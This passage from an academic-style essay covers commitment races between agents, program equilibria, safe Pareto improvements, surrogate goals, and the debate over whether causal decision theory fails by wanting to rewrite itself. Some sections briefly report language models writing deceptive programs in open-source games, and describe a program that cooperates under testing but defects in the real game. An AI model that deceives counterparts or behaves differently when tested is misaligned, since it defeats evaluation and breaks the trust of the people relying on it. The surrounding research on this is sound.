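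In the online discussion of CLR's agenda, a reader suggested that agents with a suitable decision theory would solve the problem, because nobody would have reason to threaten them. The reply was that this holds only if the blackmailer knows the agent's policy before committing itself. A blackmailer that expected a different policy might already have committed to carrying out the threat.

### Programs that read one another

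One proposed remedy is to let each side's commitment depend on the other's. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other before acting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates only if the other program has exactly the same text. If both players do this, each gets 2, using the payoffs from the game between an agent and its copy. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program will not cooperate.

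Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair of programs is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. A CDT agent that expects the other player to submit this program will submit it too, because its choice of program affects what the other program does.

Conditional commitments need careful wording. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. The paper's solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting act. For example, each spouse in a divorce can hire either a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers, or a tough one, who never cooperates. If both hire flexible lawyers, neither spouse gains by switching to a tough one, because the other's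 lawyer would then stop cooperating.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. An extra space in one program would stop both from cooperating. Their paper studies programs that simulate their opponents instead of comparing text, and so respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what the opponent would do against it. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

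Other programs look for proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes one that cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. A proof that the two programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so they can find one.

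Critch and colleagues left open what this program does against its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will refuse. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), with a computer-checked proof for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "refuse" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. The first program never cooperates with an opponent that refuses, so it must refuse and get 3, while its mirror image cooperates and gets 0.

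All these programs depend on what the players can see. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the possible results are the same as in the ordinary game, leaving aside random choices. For example, if one player can only test the other's program on sample cases, that program could cooperate in the tests and refuse in the real game. Column has the same problem if Row can't see that Column has bound itself.

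Transparency also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always refuse to cooperate are still in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing its program alone. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs for repeated games and could inspect their opponent's previous program. They wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs, but models told to use deception did not do much better than their opponents. The Prisoner's Dilemma here lasted ten rounds, so some of the cooperation may have come from ordinary reciprocity and not from reading code.

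### Limiting the damage when demands clash

Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. In Chicken, these outcomes include a win for either driver, so reading each other's programs does not settle who should give way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates the problem with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Their employers' payoffs are 3 and 1 if both choose the first slot, 1 and 3 if both choose the second, and 1 each if both choose the third. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0.

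Each employer might think that the other's program will probably insist on its own favourite slot but will give way to a program that never yields. Each then submits such a program, and both employers get 0 even though the programs can read each other.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. In the meeting example, each program could make its usual demand but add a clause that accepts the third slot if the demands clash and the other program has the same clause. Both would then get 1 instead of 0.

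DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players are willing to add more flexible clauses of this kind if they are sure that others won't punish them for it. Each player is then guaranteed at least the payoff from its least favorite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the meeting example, this guaranteed minimum is 1 for each player.

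But players may make bolder demands if they know that a clash will be less harmful to them. Suppose that in Chicken, a clause makes both drivers swerve if both have committed themselves to dare, and each then gets the guaranteed minimum of −1. If each still rewrote itself only 10.9% of the time, the clause would improve their expected payoff from about −0.2 to −0.09. But once a clash is no worse than giving way, each driver has nothing to lose by committing itself and may gain 1. If both do so, each gets −1, which is worse than the −0.2 or so they could expect without the clause. A clause that let both swerve without a penalty would give them 0, but they would have to agree on it, and two sides with different ideas of fairness might not.

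CLR's agenda treats this as an open problem. CLR expects parties to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and the agenda proposes two ways to make that condition precise.

A related proposal, the surrogate goal, is aimed at threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. An agent makes itself care about something harmless, so that blackmailers threaten that instead. Suppose the agent in the virus case would pay 70% of the time, and it makes itself just as willing to pay to stop the blackmailer from burning $149 million of the blackmailer's own money. In millions of dollars, the expected results are:

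| Threat | Blackmailer | Agent, by its original goals |
|---|---|---|
| Release the virus | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 | −0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = −115 |
| Burn the money | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 149 = 25.3 | −0.7 × 100 = −70 |

The blackmailer slightly prefers the new threat, and the agent saves $45 million on average. The new threat must cost the blackmailer almost as much to carry out as the old one. If it cost only $1 million, it would be profitable whenever the chance of payment was above about 1%, compared with 60% for the virus, so many more blackmailers would try it. The agent may also need to adopt the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

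Most of this work is still theoretical. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, and find that even deciding whether an improvement exists can be computationally hard. CLR expects advanced AIs to use such improvements by default, but warns in its agenda that an early commitment could rule them out. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) therefore describes how to test whether current models endorse such commitments.

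### What it means to move first

Kokotajlo notes that a commitment race depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, so the first mover is not necessarily the agent that acts earlier. If Ben commits himself on Monday but Ada does not find out until after she has committed herself on Tuesday, he has gained nothing by being earlier.

An agent can even lose by being able to predict the other side. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) gives an example with these payoffs, where A's come first:

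| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither can predict the other, B plays left, which is better for it whatever A does. A then plays down and gets 2. But if A can simulate B before choosing, and B knows this, B is in effect the first mover, even if both act at the same moment. If B plays left, A will play down and B will get 1. If B plays right, A will play up and B will get 2. B therefore plays right, and A gets only 1.

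Slepnev's game, described in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives the weaker player the advantage in the same way. A human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each player receives the amount they wrote if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The human can write 9, knowing that the agent will foresee this and write 1.

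If each agent can predict the other, neither is automatically first. Two players who both write 9, each expecting the other to give way, get nothing. An agent might avoid giving way by refusing to look at the other side until it has committed itself. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed this in April 2025, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and now suggests only that it could stop a small clash of demands from becoming a disaster. If Ada and Ben both refused to look, each would again be committing without seeing the other's choice.

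Being first therefore means having a policy that the other side treats as fixed when it chooses its own. The advantage of this depends on how much the other side would lose by resisting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that commits itself to defecting gains nothing against an opponent that can read it, because the opponent does better by defecting too. Programs that cooperate only with cooperators can therefore wait to see what kind of opponent they face. In Chicken, a driver that refuses to give way to a committed opponent loses 9 by doing so, so each side has a reason to commit itself before the other can.

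## Whether the wish to be rewritten counts against causal decision theory

A CDT agent that expects a 99% accurate predictor to read it tomorrow would pay up to $979,000 today to become a one-boxer. Critics take this as evidence that the theory is wrong. Their argument has two premises:

1. CDT sometimes tells an agent to stop using CDT.
2. The correct theory of rational choice would not tell an agent to stop using it.

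If both premises are true, CDT is not the correct theory. Causal theorists can question how much they concede by accepting the first premise, and whether the second is true.

### Two kinds of inconsistency

Yudkowsky distinguishes two faults that the wish for a rewrite might reveal. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it prefers one choice in advance and another when the time comes, although nothing relevant has changed. It is reflectively inconsistent if it wishes it had a different decision procedure.

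He illustrates the first fault with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose someone with these preferences has a 34% chance of reaching a final round that pays $2,400 for certain. Before knowing whether they will reach it, they will pay a penny to replace the certain prize with the 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. If they get through, they will pay another penny to switch back, which leaves them with the original prize and two cents poorer.

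A CDT agent seems to reverse its preferences when it pays on Sunday for a restriction that it would pay to remove the following Saturday. Causal theorists reply that the two decisions have different effects, since only Sunday's can influence the forecast, and that the agent's preferences between sums of money never reverse.

Yudkowsky answers that only outcomes should count, and last-minute one-boxers receive as much as people who bound themselves days before. The CDT agent therefore gives something up to bind itself in advance, when a last-minute one-boxer gets the same payoff without doing so.

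To show that he is not singling out CDT, he describes a case that poses a problem for evidential decision theory (EDT). A trial randomly gives each participant one of two sodas. The first creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second for vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda will later receive $1,000,000. Participants then choose an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda.

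When choosing which flavour to eat, an evidential agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. Before the trial, though, binding itself to a flavour would give it no evidence about which soda it would get. Vanilla would then be worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so it would pay up to $1,000 to bind itself to vanilla.

An evidential theorist could say that choosing vanilla is worse news after drinking the soda than before. Yudkowsky thinks we should reject this excuse, because people who choose vanilla receive the same money whether they choose it before or after drinking the soda. He says fairness then requires us to reject the causal theorist's excuse too.

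But a causal theorist can consistently reject one excuse and keep the other. According to CDT, an act's effects give reasons for or against it, but its value as news does not. Yudkowsky admits that his argument "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement".

The charge of reflective inconsistency is harder to deny. Yudkowsky asks causal theorists to concede that, before the predictor reads it, a CDT agent that cares only about money would rather have a different program. The first premise is therefore true, but even Yudkowsky, a critic of CDT, does not think such a wish always shows irrationality. In one of his examples, a superintelligence rewards people for choosing alphabetically, so anyone who maximises expected utility would want a different procedure.

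### The best plan and the best act

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has a way of pressing the charge that does not depend on influencing the predictor. Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, discusses Ahmed's example, Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

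| | Forecast was one box | Forecast was both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on a right forecast | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on a wrong forecast | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on a right forecast | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on a wrong forecast | $175 | −$25 |

Once the agent has chosen its boxes, it is confident that the predictor foresaw the choice, so it bets that the forecast was right and ends up in the first or third row. Whatever the forecast was, the fourth row does better than the first, and the second does better than the third. Causal theorists recommend two-boxing in the original problem because it is sure to do better than one-boxing. Here their theory leads to a pair of choices that is sure to do worse than another pair, and Ahmed concludes that the original principle has lost its motivation.

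Schwarz replies that an agent should make the most of what it controls, and at each step it controls only one of the two choices. Its later self is like the other prisoner in a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners who both confess would have done better if both had kept quiet, but neither could bring that about alone. If the agent could make both choices at once, it would evaluate them together, and CDT would recommend something different.

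The same reply explains the wish for a rewrite. On Sunday the agent can choose a plan that covers both the scan and the boxes, but on Saturday it can choose only between boxes. A causal theorist should expect the best plan to include an act that is not the best option when the agent has to perform it.

### "Why ain't you rich?"

The objection to CDT also draws on an older complaint that people who take one box usually leave as millionaires and people who take both usually do not, although both groups want the money. Gibbard and Harper (1978), who developed an early version of CDT, put it as "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

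Gibbard and Harper (1978) argued that someone who predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis (1981) likewise wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, grants that this reply makes the causal position consistent, but says it will not persuade evidential decision theorists, who hold that an act a predictor reliably rewards in advance is the rational one.

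Like Yudkowsky, Greene (2013) objects in *Rationality and Success* that the predictor responds to what people will do, not to whether it is rational. If a follower of CDT would feel unbearable guilt after cheating the driver in Parfit's desert, it would be rational for him to pay her, and she would still rescue him. Causal theorists can still say that the rewarded choice happens to be irrational, but they must then accept that being rational can leave people worse off even without false beliefs or bad luck.

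Defenders of causal decision theory can also point out that evidential decision theory has the same problem. When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, evidential agents take both, and the large one is usually empty. Arntzenius described a case where they do worse than causal agents. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet.

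The causal agent ignores the announcement, since it has no effect on the game, and bets on the Yankees every time. It expects to gain $7 over the series. The evidential agent reasons that if it will win, it would rather win $2, and if it will lose, it would rather lose $1, so it bets on the Red Sox every time. It expects to lose $7.

These cases show that EDT agents' greater wealth in Newcomb's problem does not prove that EDT is right. Both theories might be wrong, so the cases do not show that CDT is right either.

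Joyce's reply, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), concedes more to the critics. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a rich psychologist stops people on their way to the bank and offers each $1,000. The previous Friday, the psychologist deposited $1,000,000 in the account of everyone he expected to refuse. Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets nothing more, while Irene refuses it and gets the $1,000,000.

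Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were more like Irene. Rachel says she does, because the psychologist would then have made the deposit, but she still thinks Irene should have taken the thousand. Irene could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel could choose only between nothing and $1,000. Rachel wishes she had Irene's options, but that doesn't commit her to approving of Irene's choice.

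An agent that can rewrite itself on Sunday is better placed than Rachel because it can still get Irene's options. To get them, it must become someone who will choose as Irene does, so it can think both that the trade is excellent and that the later choice is a mistake.

### Whether a theory should recommend itself

Rachel's distinction explains how a CDT agent can wish to be different without contradicting itself, but it does not show that a correct theory could give its followers such a wish. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that no correct theory could. He calls a decision theory self-recommending if it permits choosing itself when used to choose among decision theories, and self-undermining if it does not.

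One of his arguments starts from the way people criticise a theory by finding a case where it does badly. Under maximin, for example, people choose the option with the best worst case. Offered either 1 for certain or a gamble that pays 3 if it rains and nothing otherwise, they take the 1. Offered a second choice, where the gamble pays 3 if it stays dry, they take the 1 again. They end up with 2, although taking both gambles would have given them 3 whatever the weather.

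Pettigrew points out that a theory might do badly in this case and well in many others. Deciding whether its successes make up for its failures requires a way of weighing them, which is what a decision theory provides. Using a rival theory to do the weighing would beg the question, so he proposes evaluating each theory by its own standard. Passing proves little, since a theory that permits every act would pass, but he thinks a theory that fails should be rejected.

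His other, more direct argument is that assuming a self-undermining theory is correct leads to a contradiction. If the theory is correct, everything it forbids is irrational, including using the theory itself. But an ideal agent, who can easily work out what the theory requires, could hardly be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct.

Pettigrew tests a version of expected utility theory in which the agent's options don't affect the state of the world, and it passes. That version excludes the effect that causes trouble for CDT, which is that adopting a decision theory before a predictor's scan changes the probability that the box will be full.

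A causal theorist can use the same fact against the direct argument, because using a theory may have effects that the acts it recommends do not. CDT could be right on Saturday that taking both boxes is best, and right on Sunday that being disposed to take both loses money. The same point applies to any theory that tells people to consider consequences, as the example of the alphabetical superintelligence shows. Pettigrew's principle therefore needs an exception for cases where somebody responds to how the agent decides, and if Newcomb's problem falls under that exception, the principle does not condemn CDT. Whether Newcomb's problem falls under it depends partly on which problems are fair, which is still debated.

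Meacham, who takes the idea of self-recommendation from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, also thinks it needs limits, because an agent can wish to follow a different policy without that wish discrediting her theory. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before she can bet on it, might reasonably prefer a policy of always betting on heads to any sensible theory. Someone who expects to start caring only about money might prefer to be bound to her present values. An alcoholic might prefer a policy of going to the bar and not drinking to staying at home, even though she knows she wouldn't keep to it.

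Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents who update their beliefs properly, keep the same values and expect to follow their theory. Even then, both theories can fail it. EDT fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and CDT fails in the story of Eve, who takes every piece of Satan's apple and has to leave Eden. CDT itself implies that she would do better to follow a rule that made her stop after a hundred pieces. Nobody in the story predicts her choices or rewards one way of thinking, so a causal theorist can't blame the failure on either.

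### Agents who cannot bind themselves

Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's loss on her inability to bind herself. They do not regard this inability as a defect in her rationality, and think that rational agents who cannot bind themselves will be exploited in some situations. Meacham draws a general principle from their discussion, which he calls the Binding Principle, and they confirmed to him that they hold it. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if the only agents following the theory who suffer that result are those who cannot bind themselves.

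Under the principle, Eve's expulsion would not count against CDT. Nor would much of the wish to be rewritten, since a CDT agent that can bind itself before the reading already gets the million. But Meacham shows that in the argument about riches, the principle helps EDT more than CDT. An EDT agent that could bind itself would commit to taking one box before seeing inside the transparent boxes, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing the announcements, so its losses in those cases would not count against EDT.

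If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, binding cannot influence that forecast, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000 whether or not it can bind itself. Causal theorists cannot use the Binding Principle to excuse this result. Accepting the principle would therefore rule out the examples they use against EDT without answering the complaint against CDT.

A causal theorist might look for a similar problem for EDT, such as an agent that has known since birth what the box contains. That agent would take both boxes and could not have committed itself to one-boxing earlier. Meacham answers that the complaint about riches does not apply here, because if the agent has always known that the box is empty, it has never expected one-boxing to make it rich.

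Meacham rejects the principle in any case. Giving an agent the power to bind itself adds options, which creates a different decision problem. A theory that gives bad advice in the original problem can't be defended by showing that it gives good advice in another.

Meacham compares it with a move that causal theorists make about a man who must choose between Aleppo and Damascus, when Death has predicted his choice and is waiting in the predicted city. Whichever city the man decides on, CDT then favours the other. Tossing a coin whose result Death can't foresee would remove the difficulty, but it would also raise his chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. The coin changes his situation, and he still needs advice for the situation without one. Meacham says that omniscience would help people too, but we don't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who lack it.

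Greene makes a similar objection about a different ability. If the traveller in the desert could charm anyone into helping him, he would get home whether or not he was going to pay. But that does not mean the driver leaves people behind because they lack charm.

Meacham accepts a more modest principle, that a bad result should not count against any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This would protect CDT only if every rival did equally badly for agents who can't bind themselves, so he constructs a rival that does better for them.

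### Acting as one would have bound oneself

Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do now whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start. The agent ranks complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem it could face, by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where CS is a strategy and w ranges over the ways the world might be. The functions ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon can be read causally or evidentially. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present situation, even if it has never made a plan.

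The agent still uses what it has learned, since a strategy can assign different acts to different states of knowledge. But it is hard to say what should count as the agent's initial credences. The beliefs it actually started with seem an arbitrary choice. Meacham prefers the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence.

The evidential version recommends one box in Newcomb's problem and also with transparent boxes, which Meacham lists as a counterintuitive result. The causal version is harder to apply. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) supposes that the prediction is made at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent stripped of all its evidence does not know whether that moment has passed, and binding itself to one box is worthwhile only if it has not. With a perfect predictor and the usual prizes, the theory recommends one box if the agent's credence that it is early enough is above 0.1%.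 But it's unclear what credence an agent with no evidence should have about the date. If its credence in being early enough were one half, the agent would switch to both boxes once the small prize exceeded $500,000.

In his 2013 dissertation, Greene tries to avoid this by having the agent choose as if it were at an earlier time but still knew what it knows now. His rule, inceptive maximisation, tells an agent to follow the plan that would have been best at the beginning. The rule has to go back to the beginning because different predictors can reward opposite choices. Suppose one psychologist gives people $1,000,000,000 if she predicts they will accept a later offer of $1,000, and a second psychologist, who reads them after she does, gives them $1,000,000 if he predicts they will refuse it. If both are right 90% of the time, people who accept receive about $900 million on average, and people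 who refuse receive about $101 million. An agent that made its plan between the two readings would take account of only the second and would plan to refuse.

"The beginning" could mean the start of the agent's life. Greene leans towards the beginning of everything, because it seems arbitrary to one-box if the prediction was made moments after one's birth but two-box if it was made moments before. A CDT agent free to choose its policy would adopt neither version, because it would keep its exception for earlier readings.

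Meacham doesn't claim to have refuted the standard theories. Under his theory, the alcoholic should go to the bar even though she expects to drink there, because the theory ranks strategies as if she were sure to follow them. He concludes that EDT and CDT have defects that binding does not excuse, but that one of them may still be the best theory overall.

### Winning without precommitment

An agent that follows functional decision theory can also get the million, without being warned of the problem or preparing for it. It chooses the output of its decision function wherever anyone has computed it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one adds 6,288 and 1,048 and shows 7,336, the other will show the same if it is working, although neither affects the other. The agent therefore does not regard taking both boxes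 and finding the million as a serious possibility, and it takes one box.

A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer does not compute the agent's decision, so a functional decision theory agent holds the lesion fixed when it imagines giving up smoking. It therefore smokes, as a CDT agent would.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if committing to an act is rational, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. Making special arrangements before each problem is wasteful, and impossible when the agent has no warning. They also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, which CDT does not. They report that Burgess, and Joyce in a 2015 conversation, accept this consequence and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

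The two sides partly mean different things by "rational". Yudkowsky and Soares reserve the word for procedures that the best theory endorses, while Joyce's Rachel applies it to a choice among the options she has. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the case from precommitment has force because functional agents end up with more. The argument from the wish to be rewritten therefore depends on the argument about riches, and a causal theorist who can answer one can give much the same answer to the other.

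Their theory also has an unsolved technical problem. Given its inputs, a function has only one possible output, so supposing a different output is like supposing that 6,288 plus 1,048 is something other than 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares had no satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition, though they note that mathematicians often reason about claims that may turn out to be impossible. Having the agent imagine using a different function would not help, because the agent would still have to imagine that the predictor, who is studying its actual function, had forecast the output of the other one.

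A CDT agent's wish to be rewritten is not an endorsement of functional decision theory. If the agent could choose any policy, it would install Son of CDT, which still takes both boxes when the predictor read the agent before the rewrite. The wish is evidence that CDT is not self-recommending, but a further argument is needed for choosing functional decision theory as the replacement.

### Testing theories instead of acts

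Greene's 2018 paper traces the dispute to a choice about what to test. He wants decision theorists to study theories as pharmacists study drugs, by asking which ones bring about good results. The approach owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Choosing at random would win half the time, but most people say "heads" and win more often than that. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, however people justify it.

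An experiment that randomly assigns acts in Newcomb's problem favours taking both boxes, even when the boxes are transparent. If the experimenter instead varies people's decision theory before the predictor examines them, followers of a one-boxing theory usually get the million with either kind of box. Greene calls theories that aim to do well in the second experiment "success-first". In the smoking case, changing people's acts or their decision theory has no effect on the lesion, so both experiments favour smoking.

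Greene says the test measures rationality only if people have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and nobody rewards them simply for following a particular theory. He excludes predictions made before the agent was born because its decision theory cannot influence them. An experiment on those predictions would test whatever process produced the agent. In 2013 he thought it was arbitrary to distinguish predictions made just before birth from those made just after. His later view fits a causal experiment better, but it means his approach cannot be used to judge the case that Meacham uses against CDT.

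Greene concludes that one-boxing is rational if decision theories are the right thing to test. He finds no existing success-first theory entirely satisfactory. McClennen's resolute choosers, for example, take both boxes if they had no chance to make a resolution before the prediction.

Sjölander uses a similar measure and reaches a more conditional result. He complains that writers on both sides say which theory does better without defining "better". He measures the average result if a policy-maker imposed one decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education.

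Sjölander proves that his own proposal, personal decision theory, is the best theory by this measure, provided that people's beliefs are correct and their theory affects them only through their acts. Under personal decision theory, each person should maximise their own outcome instead of the average for people in general. Suppose that smoking would be good for 60% of a population and bad for the rest. CDT, as Sjölander formulates it, evaluates smoking by its average effect, so everyone smokes and 60% do well. Under personal decision theory, those whom smoking would harm abstain, and everyone does well.

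In Newcomb's problem, the proof no longer applies if the predictor can detect people's decision theories. Personal decision theory takes both boxes, as CDT does. EDT does better than both theories if imposing it lowers the chance of a two-boxing forecast by more than 0.1 percentage points, and worse if the effect is smaller. The same threshold determines whether a free rewrite is worthwhile.

CDT is compatible with using either measure to choose what to teach or install. A policy-maker who followed CDT would also compare the effects of imposing each theory. But under CDT, the best act for someone already facing the boxes cannot be inferred from the best theory to impose. Greene makes that inference when he lets the success of theories determine which acts are rational, but Sjölander's results do not require it.

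### A theory of commitment

The debate could be recast by separating a theory of commitment, which covers what policies agents should bind themselves to and when, from a theory of choice, which covers what they should do when nothing binds them. CDT could serve as both, by applying the same formula to different acts. In Newcomb's problem, this would yield Burgess's advice to commit before the reading to taking one box, and to take both boxes if still uncommitted when choosing.

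If the theory of choice and the theory of commitment have separate tasks, the premise that a correct theory would never recommend its own replacement is much less appealing. Advice to adopt another procedure would belong to the theory of commitment and would not imply that the theory of choice was wrong about any act.

Critics would find the division too convenient. Greene, citing the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, notes that rules requiring an actual commitment sometimes do worse than rules requiring only a hypothetical one, because agents do not always get advance warning. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that an agent following functional decision theory can collect the million without a theory of commitment. The two sides would still disagree about a person who first hears of the predictor while standing in front of the boxes. A theory of commitment does not help that person, because they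 had no earlier chance to commit.
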